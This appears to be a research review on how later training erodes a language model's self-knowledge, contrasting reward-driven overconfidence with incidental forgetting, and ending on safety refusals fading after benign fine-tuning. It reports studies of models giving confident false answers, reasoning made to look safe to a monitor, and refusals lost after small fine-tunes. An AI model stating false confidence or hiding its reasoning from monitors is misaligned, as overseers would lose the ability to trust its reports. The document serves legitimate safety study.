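# Reward pressure or forgetting: what would degrade a language model's self-knowledge during continued training

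## What are the two ways later training could damage a model's self-knowledge?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first pretrain a model on a vast amount of text, then train it further, for instance to follow instructions or write better code. The model uses much the same weights for everything it does, so changing them to improve one ability can alter others.

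Later training can alter what a model reports about itself. A self-report is a model's statement about its own confidence, tendencies, learned preferences or internal states. Self-knowledge is the information a model has about its own knowledge limits, behaviour or internal states, whether or not it reports that information. Introspective accuracy is how well a model's self-reports match the facts about that model at the time of asking.

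Later training could lower a model's introspective accuracy in two ways. The reward might favour wrong self-reports, which is called objective pressure, or training for something unrelated might disturb the self-reports by accident, which is called incidental forgetting. The difference matters because a developer would fix objective pressure by changing the reward and forgetting by protecting the weights.

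### How later training works

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example outputs. Training lowers −E[log π(y|x)], where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to output y on prompt x, and y comes from the examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own attempts. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives the quantity that RL lowers as −E[A(x,y) log π(y|x)], where the model produces y, and A, the "advantage", is the reward for y relative to other attempts at the same prompt. Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more probable. When the reward comes from a checker that tests whether the final answer is correct, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

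Continual learning is training that keeps changing a model's weights, either over a sequence of tasks or after deployment. Its classic problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which an update that helps with the current task disrupts what the model relied on for earlier ones. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts ordinary post-training as continual learning, since developers follow SFT with one or more rounds of RL and then revise the deployed model in successive versions. Some products already learn from live use. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding model that trains on user feedback, which arrives within an hour of the model suggesting an edit.

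The continued training considered here never directly rewards or penalises self-reports. Evaluations cover only a small fraction of the situations a deployed model may meet (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026, *Strangers to Themselves*), so people may rely on the model's own reports to notice that its values or behaviour have shifted. If the training that causes the shift also makes those reports inaccurate, people can't rely on them to detect it.

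The premise covers only reports that someone elicits separately, because RL usually spreads the reward for an answer over all the text in it, so an "I'm certain" inside a graded answer is rewarded too. The premise also excludes methods that train the report itself, such as the one in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), where a model learns from labelled examples to answer the question "How did your behavior change after finetuning?"

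### Four kinds of self-knowledge

Researchers have tested at least four abilities under this name, and nothing guarantees that training affects them alike.

A model's self-knowledge may include whether its answer is right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models answer trivia, arithmetic and coding questions and then judge whether their own answers were true, using the probability a model gave to "True" as its confidence. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The team worried that part of this skill might be a sense of how hard a question is for anyone. They partly addressed this by comparing two models of similar ability but different pretraining data, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. A confidence figure that the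 model writes out ("I am 90% sure") is called verbalized confidence, and it can differ from the probability the model gives its own output.

A model may be able to predict its own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as whether their output would be even or odd if they had to continue the sequence "1, 4, 6". They then gave the model only the sequence in a separate conversation and compared its output with its prediction. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was right 32.6% of the time on unfamiliar datasets, no better than always guessing the most common response. Training on self-prediction raised this to 49.4%. In a more telling comparison, Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, even though GPT-4o had been trained on the same facts about Llama.

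A model may describe a tendency it acquired in training. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, fine-tuned a model to prefer a large, uncertain payoff to a smaller guaranteed one. When asked "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", the model reported this preference, although no training example had described it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues in which two fine-tuned models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute of a choice. Their reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. It is unclear what these results mean, because the models may have been monitoring the process that produced their choices, or they may have looked up a stored fact about the preference that fine-tuning left behind.

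Finally, a model may detect an internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations (the numbers passing through the network) of an Anthropic model while it processed text in capital letters, and took the difference between these and its activations on a control prompt. He added this difference to the model's activations during an unrelated exchange and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. In the published example, the model reported one and linked it to loudness or shouting. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injected thoughts about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls reports of momentary states like these state introspection, and reports of lasting learned behaviour trait introspection.

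For all four, we want more than accuracy. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, call a report faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if the process it describes causes the report. A model that learned by rote to call itself cautious gives a faithful report while it happens to be cautious, but the report will stop being faithful if later training makes the model incautious.

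### Measuring confidence

Calibration is the easiest aspect of self-knowledge to score. It is the match between a model's stated or implied confidence and how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

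| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 |
| 65% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 points |
| 75% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 10 points |
| 85% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 15 points |
| 95% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 20 points |

The bins are equal in size, so the ECE is (0 + 5 + 10 + 15 + 20)/5 = 10 points, or 0.10, where zero would be perfect calibration.

A second measure, AUROC, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example it is about 0.59. If the model instead wrote 60% wherever it wrote 65%, 65% wherever it wrote 75%, and so on down the table, the ECE would fall to zero but the AUROC would stay at 0.59, because the answers would keep the same order of confidence. A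 model can therefore be poorly calibrated and still have intact information about which answers are doubtful. Kadavath and colleagues found something similar in models trained on human feedback, which looked miscalibrated until a simple rescaling of their probabilities corrected most of the error.

### The two mechanisms, in words and in symbols

Objective pressure occurs when the same changes that raise the reward or lower the training loss also make self-reports less accurate. The standard example is overconfidence after reinforcement learning. Incidental forgetting occurs when weight changes made for other purposes damage self-reports, though nothing in training favoured that effect. It is usually compared to the loss of safety behaviour after harmless fine-tuning.

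To put this formally, let S be the self-report error, as a function of the weights. (ECE jumps when an answer crosses from one bin to the next, so a smoother error suits the calculus better, such as the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome.) Let d be the weight change, a list with one entry for every weight. For small changes,

ΔS ≈ ∇S · d + ½ dᵀHd.

The gradient ∇S measures how steeply the error rises as each weight increases, so the first term is positive when d points in a direction where the error rises. The Hessian H measures curvature, which is how the slope changes as the weights change. The second term is the error added by moving either way along directions where the error curves upward. Doubling d doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

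Pressure from the objective gives the first term a consistent sign. A small training step that raises a reward R moves the weights by roughly d = η∇R, where η is the step size, so the first term becomes η(∇S · ∇R). If the reward and the self-report error rise in partly the same direction, each step adds to the error.

Under forgetting, no such link determines the sign of the effect. The extreme case is a change in a purely random direction. Its first-order effect averages zero and is typically smaller than that of a change of the same size along the gradient by a factor of √n, where n is the number of weights, or about 32,000 for a billion weights. On average, only the curvature term remains. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected loss of safety behaviour in this case as η²/2n times the total curvature, which is tiny in a large model.

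Real fine-tuning harms safety far more than that, and they conclude that the random picture is wrong. Safety depends on a few sharply curved directions. In their account, a fine-tuning run may start at right angles to those directions, but the curvature of the new task's loss then bends its path into them. Accidental damage can therefore be large, and can recur from run to run, even when nothing in the reward favours it, so "not selected for its effect on S" in the definition does not mean "random".

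*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same expansion to honesty about the limits of a model's knowledge. It drops the first (gradient) term by assuming that the original model is already at an optimum, where the slope is zero. This assumption is reasonable for a behaviour that earlier training optimised, but much less so for an ability that nobody trained, such as describing a learned taste for risk. Nothing has minimised the error in those reports, so the slope need not be zero, and an accidental change could improve them as easily as worsen them.

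### A counterfactual test

An experiment could separate these two causes by training two copies of a model on the same prompts with different rewards, perhaps one for correct final answers and the other for short ones. The size of the weight change would be the same in both copies. Damage to self-reports that appears equally in both would suggest forgetting, and damage that varies with the reward would suggest objective pressure. If both occur, the shared and varying parts give a rough estimate of how much each contributes.

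Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the change in a model's weights is a poor predictor of forgetting. In a small image classifier, the summed absolute change in the weights accounted for 34% of the variation in forgetting. KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the original's, accounted for 96% when measured on the new task. In their language-model runs, it accounted for 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a looser relation, a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the drop on other tasks. An experimenter would do best to match the two copies on KL divergence and also record the weight distance. Comparing an SFT run with an RL run would not work, because RL tends to stay closer to the original model, so the size of the change would differ along with the objective.

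Two training runs that change a model by the same amount can still change it in different directions. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports much less forgetting when updates avoid the principal directions of each weight matrix, those along which the matrix stretches its input most. Two rewards could therefore do different amounts of accidental damage at the same KL because they happen to change different parts of the network. This makes a difference between two runs weak evidence for objective pressure on its own. The evidence would be much stronger if someone predicted from the content of the reward which way the model's self-reports should err, and the prediction held for several rewards.

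### Two cases the division can miss

Objective pressure can change self-reports even when no reward ever scores them, so forgetting is not the only way they could degrade. This spillover happens because unrewarded outputs share weights with rewarded ones. In the formula, ∇S · ∇R can differ from zero even though R does not score self-reports, provided the weights that make answers more rewarding also affect the reports. A model that learns to sound decisive in graded answers may also sound decisive when someone later asks how sure it is.

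Work on written reasoning provides a precedent. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training a model to produce safe-looking final outputs can make its intermediate reasoning look safe too, even though the monitor used in training had no access to that reasoning. A companion post, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, calls this effect "parametric feedback spillover" when it occurs through shared weights. The premise does not rule out a similar effect on self-reports, but whether one occurs is an empirical question.

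The other awkward case is the stale self-description, a report that was accurate but became wrong because the behaviour changed and the report did not. For example, a cautious model might correctly report that it prefers safety. If training on lotteries then makes it prefer risk, but it still reports that it prefers safety, S rises because it compares the report with the behaviour. Yet training has neither put pressure on the report nor disturbed the weights that produce it.

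Experiments have found similar lags between a model's behaviour and its reports. Atkinson and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose on behalf of invented characters with hidden preferences. Early in training, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After three times as many steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Blandfort and Pawar saw a related effect when they fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training also changed that behaviour, so the tuned model partly described how it had behaved before fine-tuning.

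Stale descriptions can also produce a false positive in the counterfactual test. Different rewards change different behaviours, so the gap between report and behaviour will vary with the reward. An experimenter who looked only at S would wrongly conclude that the objective had distorted the reports. Scoring each report against the model's behaviour both before and after the training avoids this mistake, because a stale report still fits the old behaviour, while a distorted one may fit neither.

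## How does training make a model overconfident?

Training rewards may make a model overconfident because of how developers grade its answers. Most benchmarks, and the checker in ordinary RLVR, give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model that maximises its score under this grading will answer even when it is probably wrong.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, so it is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. A model with no information about a stranger's birthday can name a date and be right about once in 365 tries, which earns more than admitting ignorance. More generally, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response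 under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes about which answers the grader will accept.

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. This is positive only if p > L/(1 + L), so a model should abstain when p is below that threshold.

| Penalty L | Threshold | Average score from guessing at p = 30% | At p = 60% | At p = 80% | At p = 95% |
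|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Rewarding abstention has the same effect. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and an error earns nothing, guessing is again worthwhile only when the chance of being correct is above 75%.

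Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow such a threshold when the prompt states it, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, with thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. At the 75% threshold, where the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, a negative total means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right. The models must have attempted many questions on which their chance of success was below the threshold.

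That behaviour is overconfident, but the test doesn't show what caused it. Benchmarks do not change a model's weights, and in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues accept that they do not directly cause hallucinations (confident, plausible falsehoods). They think benchmarks affect models through developers, who optimise for the scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked in 2025 grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Because OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly every question on SimpleQA, it gets slightly more right than GPT-5-mini, which abstains often. But o4-mini is wrong more than three quarters of the time, and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors.

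In the 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who compared models by accuracy alone would leave it out.

In RLVR the link is much shorter, because the grade is the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RLVR algorithm, has the model attempt each problem several times. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight attempts consist of one lucky guess, four wrong guesses and three replies of "I don't know". The average reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The lucky guess then has an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the other seven has −0.38. Added together, the five guesses have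 an advantage of +1.13 and the three abstentions −1.13, so the update favours guessing over abstaining. (If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the problem has no effect on the model.)

From this argument, we can predict that a model will abstain less in graded answers, but it may still keep track of what it knows. A student who guesses in an exam may likewise know they are guessing, and admit it to a friend afterwards. To predict that the model's confidence will also become inaccurate, we need a further argument about how the reward affects confidence.

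### What a correctness reward does to a model's probabilities

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, offer such an argument for one kind of confidence, the probability that a model gives to its own response. For a single problem x, RLVR maximises

J = Σ π(y|x), summed over all correct responses y.

J is the total probability of answering correctly. Developers sometimes add entropy regularisation, a term that rewards the model for keeping its responses varied. Without it, Ma and colleagues argue, J is highest when one correct response has all the probability. Their proof is that J is a linear function of the probabilities, and such a function, over all possible distributions, reaches its maximum at a corner, where a single response has probability 1.

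Their proposition that every maximum has this form is too strong. If two responses are correct, splitting the probability equally between them also gives J = 1. Since both cases score the same, the proof shows only that the reward gives no incentive to preserve variety.

The way training updates the model gives a better reason to expect it to concentrate probability on fewer responses. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A small training step then changes the score of response y in proportion to π(y)(R(y) − J), where π(y) is the probability of y, R(y) is 1 if y is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and J is the total probability of correct responses. If the only two correct responses have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, J is 0.8. Their scores rise in proportion to 0.12 and 0.04, so the more probable response increases its lead.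 As J approaches 1, the steps shrink towards zero, so the model may stop changing well before it puts all its probability on a single response.

A model that puts all its probability on one response is still perfectly calibrated if that response is right. It becomes overconfident on questions where it can't tell which answer is right. Suppose a large set of questions look alike to the model, and the right answer is A for 60% of them and B for 40%. If the model answers A with probability q, its average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q. This is highest at q = 1, so maximising reward makes the model 100% confident but only 60% accurate. Ma and colleagues make the related point that sharp probabilities learned on the training set carry over to similar new problems, where the favoured response may be wrong.

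They also try to prove that accuracy and calibration conflict in any overconfident model. They argue that the gradient that raises accuracy and the gradient that improves calibration have a negative product, after allowing for how strongly each weight affects the outputs. Each step towards higher accuracy would then add to the calibration error. Their reasoning is that correct responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so moving probability towards correct responses raises average confidence, which was already too high.

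That calculation holds accuracy fixed, but the same training step also raises accuracy. Suppose a model is right half the time, with a confidence of 0.9 when right and 0.7 when wrong. Its average confidence is 0.8, which is 30 points above its accuracy. If training makes it right 60% of the time, average confidence rises to 0.82, but the gap falls to 22 points. As long as each response keeps the same confidence, raising accuracy cannot widen the gap. Overconfidence can grow only if the responses themselves become more confident, or if confidence rises on questions where accuracy does not.

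This is roughly what they found when they ran GRPO on Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and tested it on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, sampling eight responses to each. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Accuracy also improved, which can lower the ECE even as a model becomes overconfident. They therefore also reported an overconfidence error, which is the ECE computed only over bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so most of the overconfidence was present before the run, and RLVR increased it by about a sixth.

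Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. Over 1,000 tokens, even 99.9% per token gives only 0.37, so an average of 0.88 probably includes some adjustment for length. The reward acts on this confidence directly because GRPO makes rewarded responses more probable, so it would be surprising if response probabilities had not risen. The experiment did not ask the model to state how sure it was. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model can be well calibrated in its output probabilities and poorly calibrated in the confidence it writes out, or the reverse. The Qwen3-8B run is good evidence that the training objective puts pressure on output probabilities, but it does not show whether written confidence also drifts when the reward does not act on it.

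Changing the reward can improve calibration, as the reward-pressure account predicts. Ma and colleagues had the model state its confidence as a number after each solution, and rewarded that number separately from solving the problem. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.128, against 0.435 for the original Qwen3-8B, and accuracy matched that of ordinary GRPO. Two earlier methods, which mixed calibration into the reward for correctness, also lowered the ECE on the competition problems but reduced accuracy somewhat. These improvements don't prove that the reward caused the original miscalibration, because training directly on calibration could also restore an ability that the model had lost by accident.

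A developer could also reward false confidence explicitly. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The model earned +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for using words that express certainty. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the resulting model had an ECE of 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model and 0.099 for a copy fine-tuned on ordinary trivia. Despite the paper's title, neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.38 and p = 0.41).

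The study is still somewhat relevant because the reward and the measurement concerned different outputs. The reward favoured confident words, while the ECE came from the probabilities of options A to D. No large spillover from words to probabilities appeared, but a small one could easily have escaped notice, since the 95% interval around each ECE is about 0.05 wide. The pressure was also mild, as training lasted only 750 steps and penalised moving far from the original model. Before training, Qwen3-8B had corrected the planted error in two of the three responses that Sahoo inspected.

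### Why text prediction favours calibration

If rewards for correctness favour excessive certainty, we should expect training without such rewards to do less harm. There is a good theoretical reason to think so. Consider again the questions on which A is right 60% of the time. Pretraining minimises the same kind of loss as SFT. If the model gives A probability q, that loss averages

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

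The loss is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.673. It rises to 0.696 at q = 0.7 and grows without limit as q approaches 1. This loss therefore favours a confidence of 60% on the same questions where a reward for correctness favours 100%. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the contrast with histograms that OpenAI published for GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards.

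The reasoning is simple for multiple choice, where one token is the whole answer. With open questions, a model can express the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris", so the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of its confidence in the answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure confidence in the meaning instead. They draw 50 responses to each question, group those with the same meaning, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where its confidence is 70%, its most common answer is right 70% of the time.

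Calibration needs an explanation because nobody trains for it directly. Suppose the model is right on only 60% of the questions where it has 70% confidence. It could then lower its loss by making every wording of its leading answer a little less likely whenever its confidence is 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume, plausibly, that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, but they prove only weaker versions of this assumption.

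The model would also have to start applying the rule at the first token, before it had produced an answer, so it would need information about which answer it was likely to give. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters and gave each a LoRA, a small set of extra trainable weights. They trained it to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from the question alone. The models that could learn this easily were also better calibrated. On this account, calibration after pretraining depends on a form of self-prediction, and would suffer if later training damaged that ability.

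The results of more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models fit the theory fairly well. Models that had only been pretrained, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Models with further training were often overconfident.

The most useful comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B: one with only pretraining, one with SFT added, and one with SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Since the SFT and DPO versions were trained the same way until the DPO stage, the comparison suggests that DPO caused the miscalibration. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, and DPO is not RLVR. According to the theory,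 reinforcement learning removes the reason to expect calibration to survive, but it does not necessarily break calibration.

Calibration can also fail without any change to the weights. The pretrained models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the 50 responses than its accuracy warranted. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted some failure here, because a model that needs to work through a problem can't predict its answer in advance. Comparisons of a model before and after RLVR should therefore keep the style of response the same, or a change in how the model reasons could be mistaken for damage from the reward.

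A model can also have well-calibrated output probabilities and still make many false statements. A pretrained model may spread its probability over many possible dates for an obscure person's birthday, in proportion to how likely each one is. It is then well calibrated, but nearly every date it produces is wrong. Kalai and colleagues show, in a simplified setting, that a calibrated model's rate of such errors should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Training it to reply "I don't know" instead would make it more honest about its limits, but its probabilities would no longer match the training text as well. A drop in this kind of calibration therefore doesn't always mean a loss of self-knowledge.

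### Overconfidence without a reward

Some older experiments found damage where the theory would predict little. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, to follow instructions. They used ordinary SFT, with no reward, and it generally made calibration worse. Longer training did more harm. The harm was greatest with Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses written by another language model, and smaller with more varied conversations written by volunteers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model trained on ranked responses, then added no significant harm.

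An uneven comparison may explain why these findings reverse the usual story, with the supervised stage harming calibration and the reward stage doing no damage. Zhu and colleagues used a LoRA for the RLHF stage, which left the original weights fixed, and their own SFT experiments showed that this method limits the harm to calibration. The reinforcement learning also started from a model whose calibration SFT had already made worse. Their result is best read as a description of one 2023 recipe, and it doesn't outweigh the later evidence from Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B.

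Zhu and colleagues found that SFT can harm calibration, whereas the Mistral comparison found little damage from it. The two results may be compatible, because the text-prediction loss favours calibration on the text a model trains on, and the theory gives no guarantee for other text. Zhu and colleagues trained on a small dataset three times. When a model trains on the same response repeatedly, it can keep lowering its loss by giving that exact response a probability near 1, and the resulting certainty may extend to questions outside the dataset. This reading is supported by the model's results on a multiple-choice benchmark, where it was better calibrated than the original LLaMA after one pass through the volunteers' conversations but got worse with further passes.

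*Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023) attributes a similar loss to forgetting. The study used RoBERTa, an older model that learned to fill in hidden words. It was well calibrated at that task, with an ECE of between 2.7 and 7.5 percentage points on seven datasets. The researchers then fine-tuned it to judge whether two questions from a website mean the same thing. Its confidence rose throughout training, and most where it was least justified. On encyclopedia text, to which the task did not apply, average confidence approached 100% after three passes through the data. The model's internal representations of text from different sources also became harder to tell apart, which may explain why it treated unfamiliar input as familiar.

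If forgetting caused the overconfidence, keeping the original features should reduce it. He et al. tried freezing most of the weights, pulling the weights back towards their original values, and continuing to train the model to predict hidden words during fine-tuning. All three methods improved calibration over ordinary fine-tuning, especially on text from outside the training domain.

Two of these remedies, freezing weights and pulling them back, do not separate forgetting from objective pressure. They protect old abilities but also limit how far the new objective can raise confidence, so an improvement could come from either effect. Continued practice on hidden words targets forgetting more specifically, because it leaves all the weights free to move. This method gave the lowest ECE, but He and colleagues combined it with label smoothing, which directly discourages predictions near 100%.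 The experiment makes it likely that forgetting contributed to the overconfidence, but does not show how much.

Supervised training can also push a model towards overconfidence through its examples. Most question-answering datasets pair each question with a plain answer, whether or not the model knows the fact. When the model doesn't know it, it can lower its loss only by memorising the answer or by becoming more likely to give definite answers in general. The second change results from objective pressure, because the adjustment that lowers the loss also makes the model assert things it doesn't know.

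This happens on a large scale. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) estimates how many of the facts in three such datasets the small open model Llama 3.2-3B already knew.

 

The researchers had Llama attempt each question five times and used a larger model to judge the answers. Llama never gave the right answer to 67% of the medical questions, 48% of the general ones and 14% of the science ones. Ordinary SFT would still train it to state an answer to all of these questions.

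For contrast, *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* tests a method that weights each example by how often the model had already answered it correctly in five attempts. An example the model always got right counts six times as much as one it never got right. If the model had failed all five times, the researchers also added a special "I don't know" token after the answer. On the science questions, 37% of the trained model's answers were wrong, compared with 78% of those it marked with the token. On the medical questions, the figures were 81.5% and 91%. Accuracy was within two percentage points of ordinary SFT on all three datasets. A small model can therefore learn to flag many of its own gaps with little effect on accuracy, but ordinary SFT doesn't train it to. Because the researchers trained this self-report directly, its success doesn't show how well an untrained report would work,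 or whether internal signs of doubt survive in a model that has stopped expressing them.

The amount of training also matters. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on new information reduced hallucinations at first and increased them later. An SFT dataset full of unhedged assertions can push a model towards overconfidence, and a reward that penalises errors can push it the other way, so we can't attribute reward pressure only to reinforcement learning and forgetting only to SFT.

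### How often current models guess

The leading models of late 2026 differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) built the AA-Omniscience benchmark partly because it thought, like Kalai and colleagues, that grading without penalties encourages models and their developers to attempt every question. The benchmark's net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, and subtracts nothing for a refusal. This is a penalty of 1, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above the 50% threshold.

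Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the answer. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it refused. In the firm's figures from October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Its October report *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and its November report *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* gives 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, each set to maximum effort. If two models each answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, one with a rate of 4% would get about 2 of the remaining 40 wrong and decline 38, while one with a rate of 59% would get about 24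 wrong and decline 16.

Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%. The comparison is rough because the benchmark version has since changed, but a fall from 88% to 4% is far too large for that change alone to explain. It suggests that developers can train a highly capable model that guesses far less. The scores don't show what Google changed.

A model could achieve a low rate by refusing whenever it had the slightest doubt, so a low rate doesn't establish good calibration. It also doesn't measure how sure the model would say it was if asked. Developers publish little data on calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures. The GPT-4 report is an exception, as it showed how reinforcement learning affected calibration.

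## Why does safety behaviour fade when a model is trained on something else?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Those refusals often weaken when someone fine-tunes the model on other data, even if the data contains nothing harmful. Researchers have measured this loss in many models and disagree about its cause, so it is a useful guide to how accidental damage works. (Forgetting may also explain some of RoBERTa's lost calibration, but we know much less about that case.)

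Researchers usually measure safety behaviour by the attack success rate. They give the model a fixed set of harmful requests, and a judge, usually another language model, decides which responses are unsafe. The rate is the share of responses judged unsafe, so a model that refuses every request scores zero.

### How much safety a model loses

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that safety behaviour fades when a model is trained on something else. In 2024, Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on standard instruction datasets. Springer and colleagues reported that refusals dropped sharply within five training steps.

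The amount of damage depends heavily on the task. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 examples to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on one of three ordinary tasks. The attack success rate was 66.0% after 5,000 mathematics word problems, 46.4% after 10,000 programming tasks, and 6.2% after 5,000 film-review sentences, which the model had to label as positive or negative.

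Training on a very small dataset can be enough to make safety behaviour fade. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on harmless examples from Alpaca, either updating all the weights or training only a LoRA. Alpaca is also the instruction dataset that damaged LLaMA-7B's calibration the most.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B attack success | Qwen2.5-7B attack success |
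|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 57.9% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 9.1% |

Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection when all the weights could change. A version of Llama trained on 10,000 extra refusals started at 0% and rose to 59.6% after the same 100 examples.

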